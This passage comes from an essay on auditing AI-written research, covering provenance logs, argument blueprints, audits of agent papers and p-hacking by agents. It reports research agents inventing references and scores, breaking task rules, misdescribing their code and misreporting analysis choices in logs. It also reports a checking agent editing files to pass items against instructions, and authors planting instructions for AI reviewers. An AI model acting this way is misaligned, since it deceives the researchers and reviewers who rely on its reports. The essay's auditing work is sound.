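A research agent's software can automatically log every action in order, but the log doesn't show why the agent took an action or whether that action supports a claim. The log for the yield experiment might show that the agent opened `yields.csv`, removed two rows, ran the script, downloaded a paper and wrote a paragraph. The entries would be the same whether the agent removed the rows because the stirrer had failed or because the yields were disappointing. The log would also show that the agent downloaded the paper before writing about clumping, but not whether the paper supports clumping as an explanation.

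*DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes a system for developing hypotheses in which a provenance link establishes only that somebody used or produced an item, and a separate scientific assessment determines whether the item supports a claim. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, also asks for records of which data supported which conclusion and which experiment tested which hypothesis. Existing tools such as MLflow automatically save a program's settings, results and files, but Mo notes that their developers built them for engineering teams rather than for scientific review.

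The chemist still needs the log as well as the blueprint, because the blueprint contains only what its author chose to include. If the agent had tried 20 statistical tests and reported only the one that worked, its blueprint could be tidy. Mo cites a study of two automated research systems in which Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect faults of this kind, which were easy to miss in the final papers.

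### When the extra work pays

Recording an argument in this way saves time overall if

> N × s > c

where N is the number of readers who check the argument, s is the time that each of them saves, and c is the author's extra time. N does not include people who only skim the paper or cite it. Ma's case depends on the author paying c once while every later reader gains s.

The number of careful readers varies widely between papers. Suppose that a journal publishes 1,000 papers a year and requires a blueprint for each. A blueprint takes six hours to make and saves each careful reader an hour and a half, so it needs more than four such readers to pay for itself. Most of the papers have only three:

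| | Papers with 3 careful readers | Papers with 40 careful readers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 900 | 100 |
| Authors' extra time | 5,400 hours | 600 hours |
| Readers' time saved | 4,050 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Net saving | −1,350 hours | 5,400 hours |

The journal's rule saves 4,050 hours in total, but for nine papers in ten it takes more time than it saves. The journal could ask for blueprints only when a paper begins to attract attention, but the referees would already have read it without one. Even researchers who write the 100 popular papers spend six hours each to save other people time, and they have little reason to do so unless someone rewards them. Blueprints can therefore be worthwhile according to the formula in a field where nobody makes them, which fits Ma's explanation of why the earlier formats stalled.

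Ma expects AI to change this by doing much of the structuring. In the prototype, an agent can already edit a blueprint while the author works on the same file. If c fell from six hours to two, structuring even a paper with three careful readers would save two and a half hours overall. But those two hours must include the author's time checking the agent's draft. If authors skipped that check and readers had to compare every edge with the paper, s might fall to half an hour, and structuring the same paper would again take more time than it saved.

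The saving is still untested. Ma suggests measuring how long blueprints take to write and to check, and comparing how many errors reviewers find in blueprints and in ordinary papers. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who put research into a package containing the reasoning, the code, the raw results and a record of failed attempts. AI agents that used these packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents that had the paper and its code. With the packages, success at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. These figures measure the accuracy of AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how much time a human referee would save. The record of failed attempts helped agents make faster progress on open-ended tasks, but it could keep a capable agent from trying something different.

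### What a graph can lose or hide

Some critics worry that a graph loses the nuance of prose. A chemist might write that the additive "seems to help, at least with this batch of catalyst", and the node would read "the additive raises the yield". Ma replies that authors can attach text to every node and edge, and that readers can still consult the paper for whatever the graph leaves out. This preserves the nuance but weakens the claim that graphs save time, because a referee who needs the qualifications has to read both the graph and the paper.

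An author can also hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large node. Ma acknowledges this limitation, because the automatic checks catch only symptoms, such as a claim without grounded support. In a poorly planned Lean project, all the difficulty can likewise end up in one lemma, but people discover it when they try to prove the lemma. In a blueprint of an experimental paper, the large node can remain unless a reviewer asks the author to break it up.

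Blueprints also don't stop fraud. A language model that can write a plausible paper can also write a plausible graph, and ScientistOne's audit of AI-written papers found invented scores and references, the kinds of items that a graph's evidence nodes would contain. Ma claims only that a graph makes the author's commitments explicit, so that a reviewer can challenge one connection at a time and notice some contradictions more easily. This helps if the reviewer opens the evidence. Passing the automatic checks would be almost no evidence against fraud, because a dishonest author could have the model revise the graph until the warnings disappeared.

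A shared graph might also impose one reading of the evidence. Two chemists could disagree about whether the paper in E2 contradicts C1 or only shows that the additive fails with some catalysts, but the author has to choose one edge. Ma answers that a blueprint records only what its author asserts, that reviewers can dispute it, and that each field can change the vocabulary. Still, later readers may accept the author's edge by default, particularly if programs collect edges from thousands of papers and leave out the disputes. Ma considers the problem unsolved.

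Ma limits the proposal to research built on claims and evidence, and concedes that the format may not suit interpretive and ethnographic work. An anthropologist who spends a year in a laboratory, for example, may interpret one episode in light of many others, and her account may not divide into claims that readers could check separately. A journal covering several disciplines would therefore need to allow exceptions, or it would favour work that is easiest to draw as a graph.

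### One record for people and one for machines

Ma's two documents resemble a proposal by Ross King, who helped create the Robot Scientist programme. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that an AI system should produce two connected records of its work, an idea he credits to a 2009 paper he wrote with colleagues. People would read a conventional paper that explains the question, methods, evidence, conclusions, limitations and significance. Programs would use a structured record of the claims, evidence, protocols, data, analyses and uncertainty, with their provenance and relation to earlier work.

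King's machine record covers more than Ma's blueprint, which focuses on how an argument fits together and is meant for both people and programs to inspect. King also sets a stricter rule for the prose. A reader should be able to trace every factual statement in a machine-written paper to a publication, a dataset, a recorded experiment, an analysis that can be run again, or a formally verified deduction. The prose should also preserve uncertainty, and King warns against presenting an association as a cause to make a sentence read better.

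Two records can become inconsistent, as the informal and formal parts of Lean projects did when people had to update both by hand. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by generating part of one from the other. A research agent could likewise write its paper from the structured record and link each sentence to the entry it came from. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes an open-source workbench that saves research sessions as structured packages. In one test, a rerun on fixed inputs reproduced two saved tables exactly. The linked account for human readers, which would distinguish recorded facts from interpretation, is still only planned.

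With such links in the paragraph that the invented agent gave the chemist, the sentence about a higher yield would lead her to C1, and the one about clumping would lead her to C2, where she would see that nothing supports the claim. She would find no entry for the agent's statement that the additive was "suitable for routine use".

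## What audits of AI-written research have found

Evidence links are useful only if somebody follows them. Several research groups have now done this for AI-written papers, comparing their claims with the underlying code, logs and sources. Such an audit takes much longer than reading the paper, so it is worthwhile only if it finds faults that readers miss.

### Running the code behind a paper

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) compared results and narratives most directly. They chose mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, because its experiments run entirely on computers and an auditor can repeat them. They collected 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten trying to replicate published findings and ten working on open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers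 produced the other ten.

The team then built MechEvalAgent, a group of auditing agents that work through a yes-or-no checklist. The checklist covers coherence (do the conclusions match the recorded results?), reproducibility (does the code run, and does a fresh run give the same answer?) and generalisability (does the finding hold for another model or new data?). The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the numbers. MechEvalAgent audited every output three times, and an item passed only if it passed each time.

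Three of the authors also checked the outputs by hand with the same checklists, one person per output. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and flagged 51 more. If all of these failures are real, there were at least 138, of which the three experts missed 37% and MechEvalAgent missed 14%. The experts took 2.2 hours per output on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's work and about an hour for a human team's.

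One of the 51 came from a task about how a language model turns a phrase such as "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". The research agent identified the parts of the model that seemed to do this and reported a correlation of 0.66 when it evaluated them. MechEvalAgent repeated the evaluation on the whole dataset, following the stated instructions, and got 0.72. The research agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report did not mention. The human expert had noticed nothing wrong. The smaller sample gave a lower correlation than the full dataset, but anyone reading the report would have assumed that 0.66 described all the data and could not have learned otherwise from the report alone.

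The experts caught some faults that the software missed. In a study of how models handle instructions in several languages, the agent reported one neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over all the tasks, when it came from translation alone.

The count of 51 is probably too high, because MechEvalAgent had three chances to fail each item and the expert had only one. Some disagreements were also matters of taste, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The tool's developers rated its judgements themselves, at more than 4.7 out of 5. Only one person checked each output, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed.

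Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the software, one that had only the report and one that had all the files but could not run anything. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because they failed too many items. This shows that a model that can't check whether code works tends to answer that it doesn't. It is not evidence that a reader would have believed false claims. Individual cases like the 20 examples are better support for that.

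Human researchers made similar mistakes. More than 90% of the 30 outputs failed at least one reproducibility check. One published repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. Some of the mistakes auditors find in AI-written research are therefore ordinary carelessness that they would also find in human research.

The independent evaluation of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist is less favourable about what an agent can do unaided. Five of the system's 12 experiments failed, and another was reported as improving efficiency but used more computation.

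### Tying claims to evidence before writing

Meng and colleagues, who built ScientistOne at Google, try to prevent such faults while the paper is being written. They propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must lead through recorded steps to a source. What counts as a source depends on the type of claim. The examples here come from the invented yield experiment:

| Type of claim | Example | What has to stand behind it |
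|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier paper found no gain with a similar catalyst | A paper that exists and that reports this |
| Numerical | The mean yield with the additive was 75.4% | A recorded output, such as a line in a log |
| Methodological | The agent compared the means with a two-sample test | Code that carries out this test |
| Conclusion | The additive raises the yield | Other supported claims and reasoning that a reader can verify |

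ScientistOne gathers references from a scholarly database, reads up to 100 papers in full, and searches for a solution to its assigned problem. A model then drafts an outline of the argument in which every factual claim has a tag, such as a log line number or citation key. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the headline score matches the recorded one. Next, the model looks for contradictions and exaggeration in the outline, then drops or softens the claims that failed. This cycle runs at most twice before the system writes the paper.

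Writing can introduce new errors, because a paraphrase may claim more than the original. A verifier therefore compares each finished sentence with its tagged sources, and the system rewrites or removes sentences that don't match. The system also strips the tags from the final text, so a reader who has only the paper can't use them to trace a claim to its source.

The verifier matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to the log, and most of the 12 exceptions were errors in extracting the numbers. However, it accepts differences of up to 5%, so in the yield experiment it would accept 72% as a match for a recorded 75.4%. That error is almost as large as the additive's whole effect. Conclusions are even harder to check. Meng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, although conclusions are usually what readers most want to rely on.

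### Seventy-five papers from five systems

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research agents on five optimisation tasks from computer engineering, such as finding a cheap way to copy data between cloud providers. Every task came with an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. Each agent attempted every task three times and wrote a paper about each attempt.

The audit consisted of four checks. To verify scores, the auditors reran the submitted code and compared its score with the one in the paper. They used language models to inspect the code for specification violations, which are breaches of the task's rules such as hard-coding the answers. To verify references, they looked up every entry in scholarly databases. To check method–code alignment, they used language models to judge whether the paper's description of its method matched the algorithm in the code.

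| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke the task's rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
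| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The columns count different things. Each system wrote 15 papers, but the scores cover only 12 because in one task the score depends partly on the speed of the auditors' hardware. With so small a sample, a system whose scores failed to reproduce one time in five would still pass all 12 checks about 7% of the time. The sample of references is larger, but its size differs between systems. For ScientistOne it is 337, yet Meng and colleagues report elsewhere that the system's bibliographies average 55.3 entries, which would make about 830 for 15 papers. They do not explain the difference.

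"Invented" also covers more than one kind of fault. AutoResearchClaw's three entries are the same reference in three papers, with a garbled title for a real 2013 article. The system's developers had added it to a list by hand, so no language model made it up. DeepScientist's 42 are more serious because it had tools for looking up references, but in all 15 runs it wrote its bibliography from the model's memory instead.

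Human-written papers contain untraceable references too. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) examined the proceedings of four computing conferences and found no such references in the 2021 papers, but found them in between 2% and 6% of the 2025 papers. These figures are shares of papers, whereas DeepScientist's 21% is a share of references, so the gap between DeepScientist and the conference papers is much wider than the percentages suggest. If only one reference in a hundred were invented, a paper with 20 references would have an 18% chance of containing at least one.

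Some faults would have been obvious to a specialist. AutoResearchClaw reported a score of more than 1.5 million on a task scored from 0 to 1, because it had added up an internal quantity and presented the sum as its score. It measured the baseline in the same way, so the comparison made sense, and a reader who did not know the scale would have found the paper consistent.

Other faults could not be detected from the text alone. In one paper, AutoResearchClaw described a scheduling method called STAR, with a fast way of estimating costs and a particular arrangement of the most contested transactions. The code contained neither and used a slower, standard procedure instead, yet its score was within 3% of the one in the paper. Anyone building on STAR would have relied on an algorithm that had never run. In another case, Sakana's system reported a score of 25.39 for a solution that had scored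 22.79. The higher score came from a different version of the program, which the system had tested as a side experiment.

Meng and colleagues also had an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer grade all 75 papers without the audit results. Its clarity scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged 3.1 for DeepScientist and 3.0 for ScientistOne, so a reader could not tell from clarity which system had made up a fifth of its references. Its soundness scores were more informative. ScientistOne averaged highest, at 2.3, and AutoResearchClaw, whose descriptions matched its code least often, averaged lowest, at 1.1. Critical reading therefore detected some of the difference between the systems, but it could not have identified which number or reference was false.

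### When the builders run the audit

ScientistOne came first in an audit designed by its own developers. The audit checks for false scores, references and descriptions of methods, and ScientistOne's verifier checks for much the same faults before the paper is finished. Its results show that a system can be built to pass these checks, but they are less informative about faults that neither the verifier nor the audit was designed to find.

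The builders also had to adapt the competing systems to tasks they were not made for, and this adaptation caused some of the failures. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the auditors ran them alone, because they depended on helper files that were no longer there. Sakana's system broke the rules ten times by calling the evaluator from inside its own code, a pattern it had copied from code the Google team had added to its starting template. In all 15 Sakana runs, the program the team selected for the audit differed from the one the paper described, and the team did not have the papers rewritten.

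Meng and colleagues disclose this and advise leaving Sakana's system out of comparisons of rule-breaking and of how well the code matches the described method, but they consider its score results valid. However, if the audited program is not the one the paper describes, that may also explain some of the mismatched scores.

People reviewed every failure flagged by the first three checks and removed the false alarms. Nobody looked systematically for failures the checks had missed, and Meng and colleagues expect the true rates to be higher for all five systems.

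The results about references depend least on who ran the audit, because anyone can look up a title. But they may depend on the underlying model, since all five systems ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a different model might have used DeepScientist's search tools.

ScientistOne's one misaligned paper shows that tagging claims does not rule out invention. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Google's public announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives the same phrase as an example of how competing systems misdescribed their code. The appendix of the paper on ScientistOne does record such a case for AI-Researcher, but the announcement does not mention that Google's own system did the same.

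### Claims that nobody could check

An auditor may fail to find support for a claim because the claim is false or only because a file is missing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* distinguishes these cases and uses the term "claim drift" for a confirmed mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments meant to support it. For example, an agent might propose an addition to an existing model, test a replacement for that model instead, and then credit the result to the addition. Changing the design is not drift if the agent updates the claim to match.

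The audit covered XCIENTIST and three other systems. For each claim, the auditors asked whether the cited sources support the idea, whether the code implements it, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. One claim could therefore produce several records. The auditors worked with a fixed budget at first. They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the records they had been unable to settle. The last column adds the mismatches from both stages:

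| System | Records | Mismatches at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%, but the auditors could not verify about half of EvoScientist's records. The paper's main measure counts both mismatches and unverifiable claims, so a system can score badly even if none of its claims have been shown to be wrong.

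The wider search suggests that missing records hide errors. EvoScientist's mismatch rate rose to about 8% and that of Sakana's system to about 19%, while XCIENTIST's stayed near 1%. However, the model found support for most of the 198 unverifiable claims it re-examined, with 135 supported, 35 mismatched and 28 unresolved.

These labels are uncertain. People reviewed 20 selected records and kept the automated label for 14. All six changes were in the system's favour. The reviewers found support for five claims that the software could not verify and one that it had marked as drifted. They could search for evidence that the software had not seen, so they may not have been better judges of the same material. XCIENTIST's builders carried out the audit themselves, as ScientistOne's did. Each system also chose its own claims, and modest claims are easier to support.

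A claim can be false even when its records are complete. Scientists who tested statements from Kosmos's reports found about a fifth of them inaccurate despite their citations, and interpretive statements were the least accurate. ScientistOne's audit would not have detected these errors, because its reference check only confirms that a cited paper exists.

### Follow-up papers in the physical sciences

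A program could score the optimisation tasks in Google's audit, but most research cannot be scored this way. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and several American national laboratories, tested agents on something closer to ordinary science. In each task, an agent received a recent paper from the computational or physical sciences and had to choose a direction for further work, run experiments and write a follow-up paper. Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 papers.

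*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in these papers, describes three gates that each submission had to pass. The first covered integrity, including whether the reported values came from recorded outputs and whether the method matched the code. The second covered whether everything required was there, and the third whether the work met the standard a scientist in the field would expect. Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate, and the other 114 had at least one integrity defect. None passed all three gates.

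According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), some of the papers described experiments that never took place. Others gave figures that differed from the logs or conflicted with the code. Reviewers examined 64 self-assessments by the agents and considered 58 too forgiving.

The 114 papers may not all have been badly wrong, because missing a single criterion that counted was enough to fail a gate. If the integrity gate had 20 independent criteria and a careful agent met each one 95% of the time, only 36% of its papers would pass. Human scientists might also do badly under this rule, so grading human follow-up papers the same way would make the audit's result much easier to interpret.

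GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity gate in 11 of 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four, while the other six agents never passed. AI-written papers therefore don't always have integrity defects. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have made fewer mistakes than the others, or it may have overlooked the kinds of mistake it tends to make. It graded each paper four times, but this would not show which explanation is right, because it would overlook the same kinds of mistake each time. Scientists could find out by grading a sample of the papers that passed.

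### Checkers that are language models

Most of these audits used language models as checkers, because people could not have read all the code in a reasonable time. In one of Google's tasks, the checkers repeatedly missed the same trick. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it with less repeated work, and the score rose when neighbouring rows began with the same text. Some programs moved values into different columns for different rows, then restored the original column names. This improved the score but left values under the wrong headings. The evaluator counted rows and characters, which did not reveal the error.

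AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne all used this trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each program five times, and a violation counted only if at least three runs flagged it. At least three runs flagged AI-Researcher's program, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so only AI-Researcher's counted as a violation. ScientistOne's record of no violations in 15 papers therefore includes a program with the same trick that counted against AI-Researcher.

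A majority vote is a good defence against occasional false alarms, but it makes matters worse when most judges miss a fault. If the judges decide independently, the chance of catching a fault is:

| Chance that one judge notices the fault | At least three of five notice | At least one of five notices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 80% | 94% | Almost 100% |

Acting on a single flag catches more dishonest programs but raises more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of honest programs, at least one of the five will flag 23% of them, compared with about 0.1% under the majority rule. An audit could use a single flag to choose which programs a person reviews, and let that person decide. The table's figures hold only if the judges err independently. Five runs of one model are less independent than that, so adding more runs may help little.

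Agents that search longer find more of these tricks. On the table task, Meng and colleagues flagged almost none of ScientistOne's candidate solutions when each branch of its search could test four versions. They flagged about half with eight versions and about 70% with 20. An audit that catches most exploits from a brief search may therefore miss many when developers give the same agent more computing time.

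A checking agent can also misbehave in ways that a human referee would be unlikely to. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the researchers' files to make an item pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. MechEvalAgent also sometimes ran altered code when it was supposed to run an exact copy. Bai and colleagues also mention that some authors have put instructions to AI reviewers into their papers to get better scores. A language model may follow such instructions, which a human reader would ignore.

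AI checkers can still be useful. MechEvalAgent found the undisclosed use of 20 examples, which a human expert had missed despite having more time. But auditors need to know how often a checker makes mistakes before they rely on its report that a paper has no problems. They could measure this by giving the checker papers with planted errors, as could be done with a journal's referees.

### Whether auditors may rerun experiments

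Rasheed and colleagues propose a definition of auditability under which an agent fails if reviewers have to rerun its experiments. By that rule, a well-documented paper should not have needed several of these audits, which depended on running code. Auditors had to run code both to verify scores and to discover that a value of 0.66 should have been 0.72.

Better records would have made some of this work unnecessary. If an evidence link had connected the correlation to the line of code that selects the first 20 examples, a reader could have found the omission in a minute. Sakana's false score of 25.39 was already traceable to a file of side experiments, and a search is enough to find invented references. In each case the auditor has to compare a claim with a record, which the definition allows.

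Records can't replace a rerun when they may be wrong. An agent that writes a false number in its paper could write the same number in its log, and a link between the two would then look sound. ScientistOne guards against this by keeping the evaluator's outputs in a file that the writing agent can't change, but an outside auditor has to trust that the safeguard worked or run the code.

The conflict is partly about effort. Repeating an experiment often takes as much effort as doing it the first time, but that is a poor reason to exclude reruns that take half an hour of computing, as MechEvalAgent's usually did. It would make more sense to limit the total effort of an audit and let the auditor decide how to use it. An agent that supplied working code would then have an advantage over one that supplied only a graph.

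This would help much less in a laboratory, where rerunning the analysis does not repeat the measurements.

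## When every check passes and the conclusion still misleads

An auditor can rerun all the code behind a paper, confirm every number, open every source and still reach a false conclusion. The audits described so far compared claims with the material behind them, which may miss a fault in how an agent chose that material or in what the numbers represent.

### One analysis out of twenty

Suppose the additive in the invented yield experiment does nothing. The agent has recorded many measurements of each run, including the yield after one hour and after six, the purity of the product and the amount of leftover catalyst. It compares the runs with and without the additive in 20 ways, and one comparison has a p-value of 0.03. This means that if the additive had no effect, there would be a 3% chance of a difference at least this large. Many fields call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The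 agent submits that comparison with perfect provenance.

The data are genuine, the script does what the paper describes, and a reproduction gives 0.03 again. But the p-value means little, because the agent would have submitted whichever comparison came out best. Each one has a 95% chance of not raising a false alarm, so if the 20 are independent:

> Pr(at least one p < 0.05) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each at the 5% significance level, will find at least one significant result 64% of the time. With 59 analyses, the chance is 95%. The chance is usually lower when the analyses use the same flasks, because a flask with a high yield after one hour tends to have a high yield after six. If all 20 analyses always agreed, the chance would be 5%.

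A reader who knew about the other 19 tests could apply a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The 4.1-point gain in the original example has a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant if the agent made only that comparison but far above the threshold if it made 20. The record shown earlier does not include the number of comparisons.

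To expose the problem, the log has to contain every analysis the agent ran, including those it dropped, and any plan it had before it saw any yields. The software around the agent should write this log, not the agent. The log must also cover every session run on the dataset. If the chemist starts the agent 20 times and submits only the session that found something, that session's log will be complete but show only one of the 20 analyses.

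### Agents that search for a finding

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme affected none of the outcomes. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the statistical model. Four leading agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6-Luna had the highest, with 97 of 99 datasets.

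An agent that picked the best of 18 independent outcomes would have found a statistically significant result 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna presumably also varied which participants it included or what it adjusted for.

Gunsilius and colleagues then ran the same programs on new datasets with no effects, and they found significant effects only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should. An auditor who examined any one program would have found nothing wrong. The request invited a search, and a more neutral request might have led to fewer false findings. But the instructions also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, and this did not prevent the problem.

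Reviewers have trouble noticing when a reported result was selected from many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each AI agent fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and report one. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of belief on one side of the question and an instruction to be rigorous. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results, even after the researchers had scrambled the immigration figures so that no real relationship remained. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The experts saw a summary of the chosen method, about as detailed as in a typical publication, which gave no sign of the other 99 models. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also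 describes AI analysts that reach different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

The finding that a user's stated beliefs influence a model's results may already be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna also found significance in 97 of 99 empty datasets, so a model can be unaffected by its user's opinions and still be biased toward results that look significant.

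### Committing in advance, and correcting afterwards

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations, when the programme really did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets. The agents reported a significant result every time, but only half of those results remained significant after a correction for their searching. Preregistration can therefore make true effects easier to establish if the researcher knows which outcome to test, but it means giving up the open-ended exploration that many people use agents for.

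Preregistration offers less protection when the data and the model already exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run and revise an analysis with a released model as often as she likes, then register the version that worked. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which she can't have tried yet. Holding back data works similarly. A colleague could withhold half of the yield runs until the agent had committed to one comparison. If the additive did nothing, that comparison would be significant in the withheld half only about 5% of the time.

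For an analysis that an agent has already chosen, Gunsilius and colleagues take advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the chosen analysis on each. They then sort the samples by whether the p-value is at least as low as the original, and give each one to a fresh copy of the agent. If the copies choose the same analysis mainly when it looks good, the results influenced the choice. The correction is:

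> corrected p = (p × a₁) / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

Here a₁ is the share of copies that choose the same analysis on the favourable samples, and a₀ is the share that choose it on the other samples. If a₁ and a₀ are equal, the p-value does not change.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration for an imaginary think tank. It compared six welfare questions and chose one because it had "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.0123. Yet in its log it described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On the favourable samples, 79 of 500 copies chose the same analysis (a₁ = 0.158), compared with 32 of 500 on the others (a₀ = 0.064). The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.03. The result was still significant, but anyone relying on the log would have thought no correction was necessary.

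The method reduced false findings on the simulated trials to 5.1%. It used 640 reruns for each analysis, and in 19 of 99 cases no copy chose the original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate. It also assumes that the instructions stay the same. If a chemist reads the first answer and asks the agent to try something else, she has made a selection that rerunning the agent does not repeat.

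Logs let readers see the whole search. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to collect 4,392 models of the immigration question that had passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. They propose an "m-value" for any reported result, which is twice the share of acceptable analyses that give a result at least as extreme in the same direction. A low m-value suggests that the result is unusual among the results someone could have reported. But the m-value depends on which analyses are included, and agents with different instructions would supply different ones.

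Checking logs is also harder than keeping them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two research agents that build machine-learning models. The part of each agent that selects experiments for the paper could see results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to reserve for a final evaluation. It favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even if they had done badly in training. A language model that looked for faults of this kind was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Journals therefore have good reason to ask for logs and code, but a checker that is wrong a quarter of the time will still miss many faults.

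### A number that stands for something else

A detailed log may reveal selective reporting but contain no sign of a poor measure. Suppose the robotic bench estimates yield from how much light of one colour the product absorbs, and the additive absorbs a little of the same light. Every run with the additive then reads about four points too high, even though the agent planned a single comparison in advance and wrote a correct script. A second laboratory using the same kind of instrument would replicate the gain.

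The chemist could discover the fault by measuring a known amount of product with and without the additive, or by purifying the product and weighing it. But she would first have to suspect the instrument, which requires some knowledge of how it works. Replication is therefore a much better safeguard when the second laboratory measures the yield differently.

In the social sciences, a concept may not correspond to a single physical quantity. In Miao and colleagues' study, the choice of immigration measure affected the agents' conclusions more than the other choices compared. Results from models using the number of immigrants already living in a country leaned strongly towards the conclusion that immigration reduces support for welfare, while results from models using the number arriving leaned against it. Both figures can be accurate, but a conclusion about "immigration" is misleading when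 the result holds for only one of them.

A further difficulty arises when researchers use language models to produce their measurements, for example by labeling a large collection of speeches as friendly or hostile. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that the choice of settings changes the labels, so a false result can arise before any statistical analysis begins. Others could reproduce the labels exactly from a record of the model and its instructions, but they would still need people to label a sample of the speeches to find out whether "hostile" meant what the researchers assumed.

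### A database of crystals

In 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicts which crystal structures are stable. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, counts 2.2 million structures that are stable relative to those in the Materials Project, an existing database, and 381,000 that remain stable when the new structures are also compared with one another. According to the calculations, none of the 381,000 should break down into a mixture of other known or predicted compounds. These results are unusually easy to check, because each entry specifies where the atoms are and anyone with the right software can recalculate its energy.

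The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They thought the method was promising but found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries contained scarce radioactive elements, which would rule out most applications. They argued that DeepMind had produced a list of proposed compounds rather than new materials, since a compound counts as a material only if it has some function. DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted structures, a number the original paper put at 736.

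The 736 successes are good evidence that the predictions can be right, but they are only about 0.2% of the 381,000 entries. They are also not a random sample, because chemists tend to make compounds that are easy to make or interesting, and making a compound does not show that it is useful. But usefulness is a demanding standard for a list meant to narrow down a search, and a chemist can filter out the radioactive elements in seconds. Trying to make 100 of the remaining entries, chosen at random, would settle more of the dispute than further calculation.

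Many people credited A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, with discovering 43 new materials. After a correction to the lab's paper, Li recommends saying only that the lab made target compounds under stated criteria. Showing that the compounds were new would also require identifying each crystal correctly and comparing it with earlier records.

### One finding at three strengths

Li's remedy is to ask which claims a body of evidence entitles someone to make. Evidence E licenses claim C if it meets the requirements that the field sets for that claim:

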